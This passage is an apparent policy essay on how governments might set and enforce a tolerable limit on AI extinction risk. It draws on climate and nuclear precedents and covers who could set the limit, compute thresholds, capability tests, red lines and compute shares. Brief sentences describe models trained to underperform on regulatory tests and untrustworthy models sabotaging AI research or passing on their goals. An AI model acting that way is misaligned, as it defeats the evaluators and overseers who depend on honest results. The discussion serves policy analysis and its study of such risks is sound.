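The UN climate convention of 1992 aims to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate but does not define the word. The Copenhagen Accord of 2009 gave a figure of 2°C and attributed it to "the scientific view". Within a year negotiators were discussing 1.5°C, and the Paris Agreement of 2015 mentions both. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) note in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* that no scientific view identifies 2°C as the danger line. Scientists agree that dangerous thresholds exist, but where they lie is very uncertain.

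The Paris Agreement also sets no required probability of meeting its temperature goal. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change calculated that, from the start of 2020, the world could emit another 500 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C, or 300 billion tonnes for an 83% chance. Choosing between those budgets means choosing a tolerable risk of exceeding 1.5°C.

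The Paris Agreement does not divide an emissions budget among states. Each state decides on its own cuts, and the cuts they have pledged fall short of the agreement's goal. An AI agreement modelled on Paris might set a ceiling on extinction risk and ask each government for a national plan. It would fail in the same way if the plans together permitted far more risk than the ceiling.

### Limits on things people can count

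The strictest agreements limit objects or substances. Under New START, which expired in February 2026, the United States and Russia could each deploy no more than 1,550 strategic nuclear warheads. The two sides had to agree on how to count even these, and the treaty counted each heavy bomber as one warhead although it could carry many more. Once they had settled this rule, they could compare a count with a limit without agreeing on the probability of nuclear war or how much the limit reduced it.

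The Montreal Protocol did the same for the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its first version, in 1987, required industrialised countries to halve their production and use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the century, and later versions phased them out. Ozone loss lets through more of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer, but the parties did not need to decide how many extra cancers were tolerable. The protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, explain that this worked because a country that would lose more from the lost trade than it gains by free-riding will want to join, as long as it expects others to join too.

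A limit on quantity is easier to enforce, but it can leave the danger in place. Two states that each keep 1,550 warheads can still destroy each other. A cap on training compute could likewise leave the risk of extinction intolerably high if developers found ways to get more capability from the same compute.

### Bargaining when nobody knows where the danger lies

Barrett and Dannenberg tested whether fear of a catastrophe is enough to make people cooperate. They put 400 people at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1. Each chip bought paid every group member €0.05. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every player lost €15. Before buying, the players proposed a group target and pledged a personal contribution, but neither was binding.

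Reaching 150 takes 15 chips each, which cost €6. If the other nine players buy theirs, the tenth would save €6 by buying nothing but lose €15, so buying the chips is the better choice. In these conditions, Barrett writes in a paper on the theory, "nature herself enforces an agreement". In other sessions, a computerised wheel picked the threshold from between 100 and 200 after the players had bought their chips. Each extra chip in that range cuts the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer, plus the usual €0.05. The chip is worth €2 to the whole group, but a selfish player won't buy it because it costs €1.

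When the threshold was known, 18 of 20 groups avoided the disaster. It made no difference whether players knew the size of the loss or only that it would be between €10 and €20. When the threshold was uncertain, 16 of 20 groups bought so few chips that disaster was certain. The other four still faced at least an 80% chance of disaster, and all four lost when the wheel was spun. When the threshold was uncertain but the loss was known, players proposed an average of 166 chips but bought 77, and 82% of them bought fewer than they had pledged.

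In a second paper, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the range. In theory, a selfish player will cooperate only if the range is no wider than X / (c − b), where X is the loss, c is the price of an expensive chip and b is the buyer's €0.05 return on it. Here that is 15 / 0.95, or about 15.8 chips. The results changed at almost exactly that width.

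| Possible threshold | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Nobody knows at what capability people would lose control of AI, and the uncertainty is surely wider than a few per cent. The players in the experiments also knew the odds, but people negotiating over AI do not. Studies have reached different conclusions about whether unknown odds make cooperation worse, according to *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns*. If this reading of the experiments is right, governments will announce an ambitious limit, pledge less than it requires, and then do less than they pledged.

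The formula also gives a reason for hope, because cooperation can survive more uncertainty about the threshold when the potential loss is larger. If X were 100 times larger, players should cooperate across a range of nearly 1,600 chips, and extinction is a far greater loss than €15. But if a government sees only a 1% chance that any such threshold exists, the expected loss falls by a factor of 100 and the range returns to about 16 chips. For AI, then, persuading governments that the danger is real may matter more than finding exactly where the threshold lies. Experiments with students and small sums cannot test this, and these games did not reward players for crossing the threshold first.

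Better evidence might help, though later work suggests limits. Hurlstone and colleagues had groups of six play ten rounds and gave some groups a warning halfway through that narrowed the range where the threshold might lie. The share of groups that reached the midpoint of the range rose from 30% to 70% with a precise warning, but with ten groups in each condition the difference could have been chance. Their later experiment with 750 people, *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, made restraint more expensive. When avoiding disaster took three-quarters of the players' money instead of half, only 64% of groups managed it, even though they knew the threshold. A long halt to frontier AI would also be expensive.

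### Which of these conditions AI meets

A binding ceiling on the probability of extinction would go further than any of these precedents. The successful agreements had several advantages, only some of which apply to AI.

Shared measurement was the most important factor in these agreements. Monitoring agencies can measure aircraft height errors, customs officers can weigh CFCs, and inspectors can count warheads. For AI, there are shared measures of training compute and, less reliably, of capabilities, but not of risk. States therefore have a strong reason to write any risk figure as a goal or a trigger for consultation, and to attach binding duties to things they can count.

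AI also has few producers for now, as CFCs did when a small number of chemical companies made most of them. An agreement could therefore begin with a few signatories, though this advantage will fade if training becomes cheap enough for many more developers.

Superintelligence is harder to replace than CFCs were. Chemical companies could sell replacements for CFCs, so a ban cost them much less than the end of refrigeration would have. Governments could keep today's AI systems and develop specialised ones for medicine or engineering, which might provide much of the benefit. But a government that wants superintelligence for military advantage has no safer substitute.

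Visible harm helped to start several of the negotiations. Scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later, before researchers had established that CFCs caused the hole. The break-in at Hugging Face was visible too, and politicians responded within weeks, but it killed nobody. A much worse accident might lead governments to negotiate without agreeing on a numerical limit for risk. Chernobyl led to a treaty that let each state decide what level of risk was tolerable.

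## Deciding who sets the limit

Each state can choose its own limit for nuclear reactors, but somebody would have to set a single limit on extinction risk for the whole world. The main candidates are the companies that build frontier AI, national or regional regulators, a club of leading states, and a body under the United Nations. Whoever sets the limit needs the expertise to choose sensibly, independence from the developers, the power to enforce the choice, and legitimacy in the eyes of the people at risk, and no candidate has all four.

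| Candidate | Expertise | Independence | Legitimacy | Power to enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Highest | None | Very weak | Full over their own models, none over rivals' |
| National or regional regulators | Uneven | Fair, unless the government wants to win a race | Good at home, weak abroad | Strong at home |
| A club of leading states | Good if members pool it | Fair | Limited to members' citizens | Strong only with the United States and China |
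| A UN body | Still small | Good towards companies, weaker towards states | Broadest | Weak |

### Companies

Companies set the existing limits. At the 2024 Seoul summit, 16 developers promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They said they would seek input from trusted outsiders, including their home governments where appropriate, but left the final decision to each company.

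The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) notes that leading developers have begun to restrict the release of models that exceed their internal risk thresholds. But most company frameworks in 2026 still don't state an acceptable probability of catastrophe, and a company can rewrite its framework, as Anthropic did when it dropped its cyber category.

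A company can also expect to gain far more from taking a risk than it expects to lose. Suppose that releasing a model would earn $10 billion and carry a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone, and that the company is worth $1 trillion. The expected loss to its shareholders is $100 million, a hundredth of what they gain. The expected loss to the world is 800,000 lives. The company's staff would die too, which gives them a reason to be careful, but a weak one if they believe that a less careful rival would otherwise build the same model.

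### What experts would prefer

Experts surveyed in autumn 2024 generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds for advanced AI on their own. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 experts to rate their agreement with 98 statements on a five-point scale, and 166 took part. Of the five arrangements offered, participants agreed most with having panels of stakeholders set thresholds and least with having companies do so alone. They also wanted outsiders to be able to verify a threshold and governments to be able to enforce it. Their main worry was conflicts of interest, including the danger that a company would underestimate a risk, deliberately or not, and so stay below the limit.

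When asked who should provide input, the experts gave the most support to academic and research institutions and the least to the public. They also rated people's preferences lowest of nine ways to justify a threshold. This conflicts with the British principle that the final judgement belongs to the people who bear the risk. Experts may overrate expertise, although the low score could also reflect doubt that polls can measure such preferences.

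About 127 people answered the survey's question on who should decide. Most of those invited belonged to a network of policy experts run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The survey did not ask specifically about extinction, or directly whether thresholds were a good idea.

In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts about having a third party set clear red lines for risk or capabilities. A developer that crossed one would have to stop development or deployment immediately. Depending on the type of harm, between 51% and 78% agreed that this would effectively reduce the risk, while between 70% and 91% said the same of reporting safety incidents.

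About 97% of the experts also considered third-party limits technically feasible, but this is little evidence of whether governments could agree on them. Participants had to assume that the law required each measure, companies carried it out well and competent regulators oversaw it, which are the hard parts. The four types of harm were failures of critical services, damage to democracy, weapons of mass destruction, and discrimination, so the experts did not judge whether the limits would prevent a loss of control. Only 8% of them worked in industry.

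### National and regional regulators

Regulators, unlike a panel of experts, can stop a company. The European Union has gone furthest in writing rules for doing so. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, and a voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Under the code, each developer defines its own tiers of risk, mostly by capability, and explains in advance which tiers it considers acceptable. It then sends this framework to the European Commission's AI Office.

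The Commission can demand information, restrict a model's sale in the EU, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the EU lets the company set the initial limit, and it has little power over a developer that never offers its model in Europe.

The United States could stop most of the leading developers, and in 2026 it briefly stopped two of their releases. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, because officials judged its capabilities similar to those that had led to the restrictions on Anthropic. The administration made these decisions with few rules and little transparency. A government can evidently block a model without an agreed limit, but then nobody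 can predict its next decision or tell whether it made the last one for safety reasons.

Three proposals in Congress, none of which has become law, would make the process more regular. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate frontier models and block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the news outlet Transformer in December 2026.

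- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, would leave stronger state laws in force, as would the other two.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

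The MONITOR Act comes closest to making an official decide how much risk to accept, because an official who can refuse approval needs some idea of what would justify refusing. A regulator that published no figure would still be choosing one, case by case and without public scrutiny.

A national regulator's independence also depends on what its government wants. A government that believes it is in a race has a reason to approve its own companies' models, and people in other countries who share the risk can't vote it out. Sweden cannot build frontier models on its own, according to Uppsala University (2026), and the strongest cyber capability Europe can get comes from a private company under a licence that a foreign government can revoke. Better access would end that dependence, but the university's researchers argue that to address the danger, countries like Sweden need a say in how developers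 train and oversee models and in the pace of development.

### A club of leading states

Such countries could get that say by joining forces, and some began to on 9 November 2026, when President Emmanuel Macron of France brought together about 50 political leaders, company executives and researchers, many of them by video. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments that signed the resulting text: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Reports give different numbers of signatories because the list changed. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), issued on the day of the meeting, lists six governments and ten companies.

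The companies that signed accepted more outside authority than they had at Seoul. They committed to comply strictly with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. They also promised to build mechanisms to shut down models within their control, even during training and internal use. The British and Japanese governments run AI safety institutes, so the club has some expertise of its own.

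But the Paris Call did not set a limit. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, notes that the signatories have no shared risk limits, and reports the view of the French safety group CeSIA that the text lacks teeth. The phrase "national authorities" lets each government choose its own standards. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed afterwards that states could take different approaches to overseeing models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting.

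The club has one source of power over countries outside it. A Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japanese companies supply other essential equipment and materials. In principle, the Dutch and Japanese governments could withhold these from any country that exceeded an agreed limit. Doing so to the United States would endanger their security alliances with it, so this power is probably more useful for getting a seat in negotiations than for enforcing the outcome.

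Another option is the G20 group of large economies, which already includes both leading powers. The British government wants to put AI at the forefront of its G20 presidency in 2027. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, has suggested that the G7 and G20 are more focused than the UN. The G20 includes India, Brazil and South Africa, so it would be harder to dismiss as a club of rich countries, though it leaves out most of the world's governments.

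### The United Nations

The UN has the strongest claim to speak for everyone, and it has begun to build expertise. In 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members come from every region, including two each from the United States and China, and serve in a personal capacity. In February 2026, 117 states voted to appoint them and two, including the United States, voted against.

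The panel's mandate is to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", so it may describe a risk but not say how much of it to accept. Its preliminary report, published on 1 July, found a lack of reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI. It also found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models or take a meaningful part in governing them. If UN members voted on a limit today, most would be relying on others to assess the evidence.

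Governments discuss policy in a separate forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Every member state can speak there, but the forum does not make binding rules. The panel will publish its first full report in 2027. Companies will have released several more generations of models by then, so the panel also issues shorter briefs. The first brief, on AI safety and the risk of losing human control, came out on 21 September.

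On the same day, Finland and Norway launched the declaration that asked for a stronger institution. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the full text, which makes requests of three groups:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
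- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in all regions have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should consider founding an international body to set standards and help with verification. It would also "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

The first signatories included 20 states. Some reports say 22 because the list has 22 names, but Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and one name is the European Commission's president. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, India, Italy, Japan, Poland, Russia and South Korea were not on the list. The text stayed open for others to sign, and France, Japan and the United Kingdom signed the Paris declaration seven weeks later.

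The proposed institution would resemble the asteroid network more than a regulator, since crossing a threshold would oblige governments to meet but not to stop anything. Even that is only an idea to explore. The text is not binding, creates no agency and specifies no thresholds, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, would prefer something like the International Atomic Energy Agency within the UN. But DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* reports that he wants to keep other options open so that nobody rejects the institution because it would sit under the UN, a reference to Donald Trump's dislike of the organisation. Stubb may therefore have to choose between a body with the broadest legitimacy and one that the United States would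 join.

### A vote for those who bear the risk

The case for consulting the public is that experts and companies have no right to accept a risk on everyone else's behalf, a principle Häggström and the British nuclear regulators share. The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good*, signed by former presidents, prime ministers and AI leaders, similarly calls for government action that reflects both scientific evidence and public concern.

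One objection is that most people know too little about AI to choose a limit. The Australian survey gives this some support, since people's answers depended heavily on how the question described the benefits. Public assemblies are meant to address this problem by giving members, chosen by lottery to roughly match the population, time to question experts on all sides. In Ireland, 99 citizens spent several weekends in 2016 and 2017 on the country's abortion law, and 64% voted to allow abortion without restriction as to reasons. In the referendum that followed in 2018, 66% of voters chose to repeal the constitutional ban. An assembly on AI could consider concrete choices, such as whether to accept a ten-year delay to cut the risk from 5% to 0.5%, instead of picking a probability in the abstract.

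Another objection is that governments can ignore an assembly. In 2019 Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a citizens' convention on climate change "without filter", but after its 150 members delivered them in 2020, he weakened or dropped many. A government that wanted to bind itself would have to promise a vote in parliament, or a referendum, on whatever the assembly recommended.

A world assembly would also include few Americans. If 100 members matched the world's population, about 18 would come from India, 17 from China and four from the United States. The UN panel reports that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers. Its government would be very unlikely to let the assembly decide how those machines are used.

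National assemblies avoid this difficulty, and any country could hold one now. Each government would then enter negotiations knowing what risk its citizens accept after hearing the arguments. Assemblies would not help people whose governments refused to hold them, and nobody can consult future generations.

### Scientists who estimate and governments that decide

The argument for letting a scientific panel set the limit is that it has the relevant knowledge and no financial stake in the outcome. The objection is that no evidence can show how much risk is worth taking. An expert on how well AI models can deceive people has no special insight into whether a cure for ageing justifies a 1% risk of extinction.

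The usual reply is that scientists should estimate the risk, governments should choose the limit, and a regulator should compare the two. Britain divides monetary policy in a similar way. The government chooses the inflation target, and a committee at the Bank of England sets interest rates to meet it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* already leaves the scientific assessment to independent experts. Governments and international bodies nominate advisers, but Bengio and colleagues say the experts who write the report have full discretion over its content.

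Assessors also make value judgements, which blurs this division. The averaging rule alone can put the same estimates above or below a limit, so a panel that chose the rule could in effect make the decision. Governments could prevent this by fixing the rule before they see any estimates and requiring the panel to publish every member's figure.

A government that disliked an estimate could also ask its scientists to reconsider, or appoint more agreeable ones. The arrangement would be failing if estimates changed shortly before a decision without new evidence, or if ministers began to say that "the science" had set the limit. The UN panel's wish for help from frontier companies is also risky. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) quotes António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, encouraging experts from these companies to engage with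 the panel. The panel needs their knowledge, but it would be safer to have them give evidence than to let them take part in making the estimate.

### An arrangement between two powers

If the United States and China set the limit by themselves, they could enforce it on nearly all frontier development. But they have about 21% of the world's population, so about four in five of the people at risk would have no say. Critics could reasonably compare this to the planetary protection quotas, which gave the two space powers 88% of the allowance.

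The best argument for a bilateral limit is that it would make everyone else safer than no limit. Waiting for 193 governments to agree would leave people exposed, and the most reluctant governments would have great influence over the result. Suppose five governments would accept yearly extinction risks of up to 1 in 10 million, 1 in a million, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. If any one could veto a risk it thought too high, the limit would be 1 in 10 million. If a majority decided, it would be the middle figure, 1 in 10,000. But a treaty binds only the states that join it, so if all five had to sign, the limit could not be stricter than 1 in 100 unless the others offered the most permissive government something in return.

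The voting rule alone can therefore change the limit by a factor of 100,000. Another advantage of majority voting is that governments gain little by exaggerating, since one that prefers 1 in a million would not move the middle figure by demanding 1 in a billion. But states with frontier AI companies are unlikely to accept majority voting, so the remaining option is to bargain with the two governments that matter most.

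Two powers could still start an agreement and then open it to other countries. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom negotiated a ban on nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, and more than 100 other states later joined. France and China refused and went on testing in the atmosphere for years, partly because they saw the treaty as a way for the existing powers to keep their lead. An AI limit would face the same suspicion from any country that hoped to build its own frontier models.

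The two governments could reduce it by publishing the limit and the estimates behind it, letting other states nominate assessors, and giving any group of states the right to call a review. They could also share the benefits of the systems they allowed. Other countries would still have no veto, but they could see how much risk to their citizens' lives the two governments were accepting, and object before a model was built.

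## Turning a probability into rules that can be checked

Inspectors cannot observe a probability. If governments agreed on a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 a year, the body applying it would still have to decide whether a company could start a particular training run. An agreement therefore needs rules about things inspectors can check, such as chip counts and training records, and following those rules should also keep the risk down.

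Stand-ins might also let states agree on rules without agreeing on the probability of extinction. One government might put the chance of extinction this decade at 10%, another at 0.1%, and a third might worry only about terrorists with pathogens. All three could accept the same cap on training compute, much as the United States and Russia capped warheads without a shared estimate of the chance of nuclear war. But every stand-in fails to track the risk in some cases, and companies under competitive pressure will look for those cases.

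### Compute thresholds

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed treaty proposals published since 2023 and found that most rely on compute thresholds. Compute is easy to measure and tends to rise with a model's capabilities. AI chips also come from a few suppliers, so officials can count them and block their sale.

In the review, the proposed thresholds for starting regulation range from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The EU's threshold is 10<sup>25</sup>, and a US export rule, since withdrawn, used 10<sup>26</sup>.

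The latest candidate for a common compute threshold is a band of 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, which the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, proposed in July 2026. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, describes rivals as already converging on this band. South Korea's AI law and a Chinese standards framework both use a marker near 10<sup>26</sup>, and a bipartisan discussion draft in the US Congress aims for a comparable one. The band would identify the models that governments should watch most closely, without banning any of them.

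The proposal pairs the compute figure with "demonstrated capabilities well beyond the prior state of the art", and its coverage depends on whether a model must meet both conditions or only one. If it must meet both, the rule misses a developer who reaches a dangerous capability with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The capability condition has its own gap, because a series of small improvements could add up to a large advance without any one model being "well beyond" the last.

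Fixed thresholds also go out of date in two opposite ways. A threshold used to select models for closer scrutiny catches a growing number of them, because the compute behind the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to Bengio and colleagues. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will have passed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. A threshold used as a cap allows increasingly capable models, because developers learn to do more with the same compute.

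Researchers also disagree about which compute to count. Developers now get much of a model's ability from later stages of training and from running it longer on each question. If a threshold counts only the first stage of training, a company can stay under it and add ability afterwards.

### Capability thresholds

A rule about what a model can do addresses the danger more directly than a rule about compute. Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would rather limit capabilities, but they chose compute because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. A capability threshold can therefore stop a model from going further only after the model exists and could be stolen.

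The tests are also too weak to rule out dangerous abilities, and Scholefield and colleagues note that a small change in a prompt can greatly alter a model's score. Righetti, a researcher they cite, argues that a model failing a test of dangerous biology is probably harmless in that respect, but one that passes may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. Righetti would design a test by first asking what evidence would persuade a doubtful minister. One example is a controlled trial of whether non-experts with the model get further towards a weapon than those without it. This would be much more convincing than a quiz, but companies might release a new model before the trial ended.

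A single overall score would be simpler. The AI Futures Project suggests something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. But according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the index, while Fable led by 167 to 164 on software engineering. A threshold of 165 on the overall index would have covered Astra but not Fable, although Fable was better at the skill closer to automating AI research. The AI Futures Project suggests that an index for regulators might concentrate on such risky skills.

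Companies might also train their models to do badly on whichever test the rules use. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this by giving a model extra training on AI research tasks and seeing whether its score rises sharply.

### Red lines

A red line requires no probability estimate, and diplomats already know this kind of rule. A 1995 protocol, for example, bans laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, urges governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. More than 200 people had signed it at its launch, including Geoffrey Hinton and former presidents of Ireland and Colombia. The call leaves governments to choose the lines. Its accompanying examples include AI that launches nuclear weapons, AI for mass surveillance, and systems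 that people cannot stop, according to Mezha's *Експерти закликали світові уряди визначити "червоні лінії" для використання штучного інтелекту*, a Ukrainian news report.

These examples differ in whether anyone would cross the line deliberately. A government would be choosing to let an AI launch nuclear weapons, so it can promise not to. But no company means to build a system it cannot stop. A company about to train a more capable model would say, perhaps sincerely, that it expected to stay in control, and its critics would reply that the chance it was wrong was too high. They would then be arguing about tolerable risk again, which the red line was supposed to prevent.

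The MIRI draft gets around this by stating its purpose as a red line and enforcing it through a compute limit. It bans artificial superintelligence, defined as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so the draft adds that anyone who trains a model above its compute limits without permission "shall be assumed" to be trying to build a superintelligence.

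The campaign will almost certainly miss its deadline. In late November 2026, after a summit in Barbados, António Guterres was still asking governments to begin discussing a common framework for AI risk, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. A narrower line may have better prospects. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the Security Council in September for agreements that ban the use of AI to develop biological weapons. The United States opposed a global regulator at the same meeting, but a ban would not need one. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 without inspectors, which made it easier to sign but makes compliance very hard to check. A ban on using AI to develop these weapons would address misuse but not loss of control.

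### Shares of compute

The AI Futures Project proposes regulating how companies divide their compute. In its main example, at least 70% goes to serving outside customers and at least 25% to safety research that the company must publish, which leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. Companies would keep most of their revenue, so this would be cheaper than a halt. A government would also find it harder to target a company it disliked with this rule than with one based on somebody's judgement of risk, because the same limits would apply to every frontier company.

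The rule would require companies to publish their safety research because it is hard to tell apart from capabilities research. A company could pass off capabilities work as safety work, but it would then pay the whole cost and share the results with every competitor. If the rule required companies to publish too much, they might keep their best systems out of the experiments to protect their secrets, which would make the safety research less useful. The group would start the safety share at about 5% and raise it if the arrangement worked.

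Companies could exploit the customer share too. An outside firm could pose as an ordinary customer, generate training data with the company's model and sell the data back. The group would therefore forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on what customers type. A percentage also doesn't limit the total. If a company tripled its compute in a year, 5% of the new total would equal 15% of the old one.

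The group's own main criticism is that a constant share gains most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak. Extra time would be more useful later, when mistakes would be more dangerous and AI systems could do more of the safety research. If an international agreement broke down, the chips that had been serving customers could also return to research immediately, and capabilities might then advance very quickly.

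### Limits on AI that does AI research

As an alternative to compute shares, the AI Futures Project suggests that companies use AI for AI research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier. The aim is to delay when an untrustworthy model could sabotage the research or pass its goals on to its successor. The public would probably also get each model before the company's researchers could use it for AI research.

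The rule has the most effect when progress is fast, because a nine-month-old model is then much weaker than the newest one. If progress is slow, the rule costs companies little, so people who doubt that AI will soon improve itself rapidly have less reason to object.

But auditors would have to decide whether a model's work counted as AI research. Correcting an error in ordinary software presumably would not count, but the same correction in software that prepares training data might. An exemption for safety research would be useful but easy to abuse. Regulators would also need to define when a model "finished" training, since companies keep updating their models after release. And the rule only imposes a delay, since any model becomes eligible after nine months, however dangerous it is. The group mentions a fixed capability ceiling as an alternative, which would bring back all the problems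 of capability tests.

An international agreement would have to apply the nine-month rule in China as well. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at about four to eight months. If an American company followed the rule alone, its researchers could be using weaker models than the newest Chinese ones.

### What the treaty drafts would forbid

Three proposals show how these stand-ins might fit into a treaty.

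| Proposal | Forbidden | Allowed under supervision | Who sets the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC (2023) | Training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, except by one international body | Training above a lower "danger threshold", with evidence of safety | The international body |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty (2025) | Continuing with any model that poses an unacceptable risk | Training above a compute threshold, with no figure yet | AI safety institutes |
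| MIRI draft (2025) | Training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, further training of older models above 10<sup>23</sup>, and some research | Training between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | A technical body, subject to American and Chinese vetoes |

The oldest proposal dates from the run-up to Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023. Andrea Miotti's *Taking control* proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), the only organisation that would be allowed to train models above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Companies working between the two thresholds would have to convince a regulator that the risk of extinction was acceptably low. A companion text, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed that states meet every year to review the cap. The summit produced a declaration but did not set a cap.

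The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues recommend at the end of their review, contains no exemption for an international laboratory. Government AI safety institutes would choose the compute threshold and evaluate every model above it repeatedly during development. If they found a risk unacceptable, states would have to make the developer pause. This is the least expensive of the three for companies, since a model that passes can go ahead. It also depends most on an agreed idea of tolerable risk, because the institutes would have to decide what "unacceptable" meant. If the American and Chinese institutes disagreed about a model, the treaty would need a rule for whose judgement counted.

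The MIRI draft leaves much less to judgement. Training between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, and could use only techniques on an approved list. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared building. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, and people could go on using existing models. The halt could last for decades.

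MAGIC and the MIRI draft set the same cap of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, but it would have had different effects when each appeared. Miotti described that figure as around the size of ChatGPT, so in 2023 the cap would have stopped developers roughly where they were. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed it.

### How a fixed cap loosens

A cap of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would not hold capabilities constant even if everybody obeyed it. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of r every year, then after t years a run at the cap would reach a capability that took 10<sup>24</sup> × r<sup>t</sup> FLOP when the treaty began.

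Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives the most recent overall estimate of r, about 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. The table shows how much compute would have been needed at the start of the treaty to match a run at the cap.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | After one year | After three years | Time until the cap allows the equivalent of 10<sup>26</sup> |
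|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 6.6 years |
| 3 times (an older estimate) | 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 2.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 4.2 years |
| 10 times | 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>27</sup> | 2 years |
| 50 times | 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.25 × 10<sup>29</sup> | 1.2 years |

At the central rate of tenfold progress a year, developers who obeyed the cap would within two years be training the equivalent of today's 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP models, which South Korea and China single out for attention. To prevent this, the parties would have to cut the cap tenfold every year, and it would soon be too low to police. Sixteen H100s need about two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. After one year of tenfold progress, they could train an equivalent model in 73 days, after two years in a week, and after three in about 18 hours.

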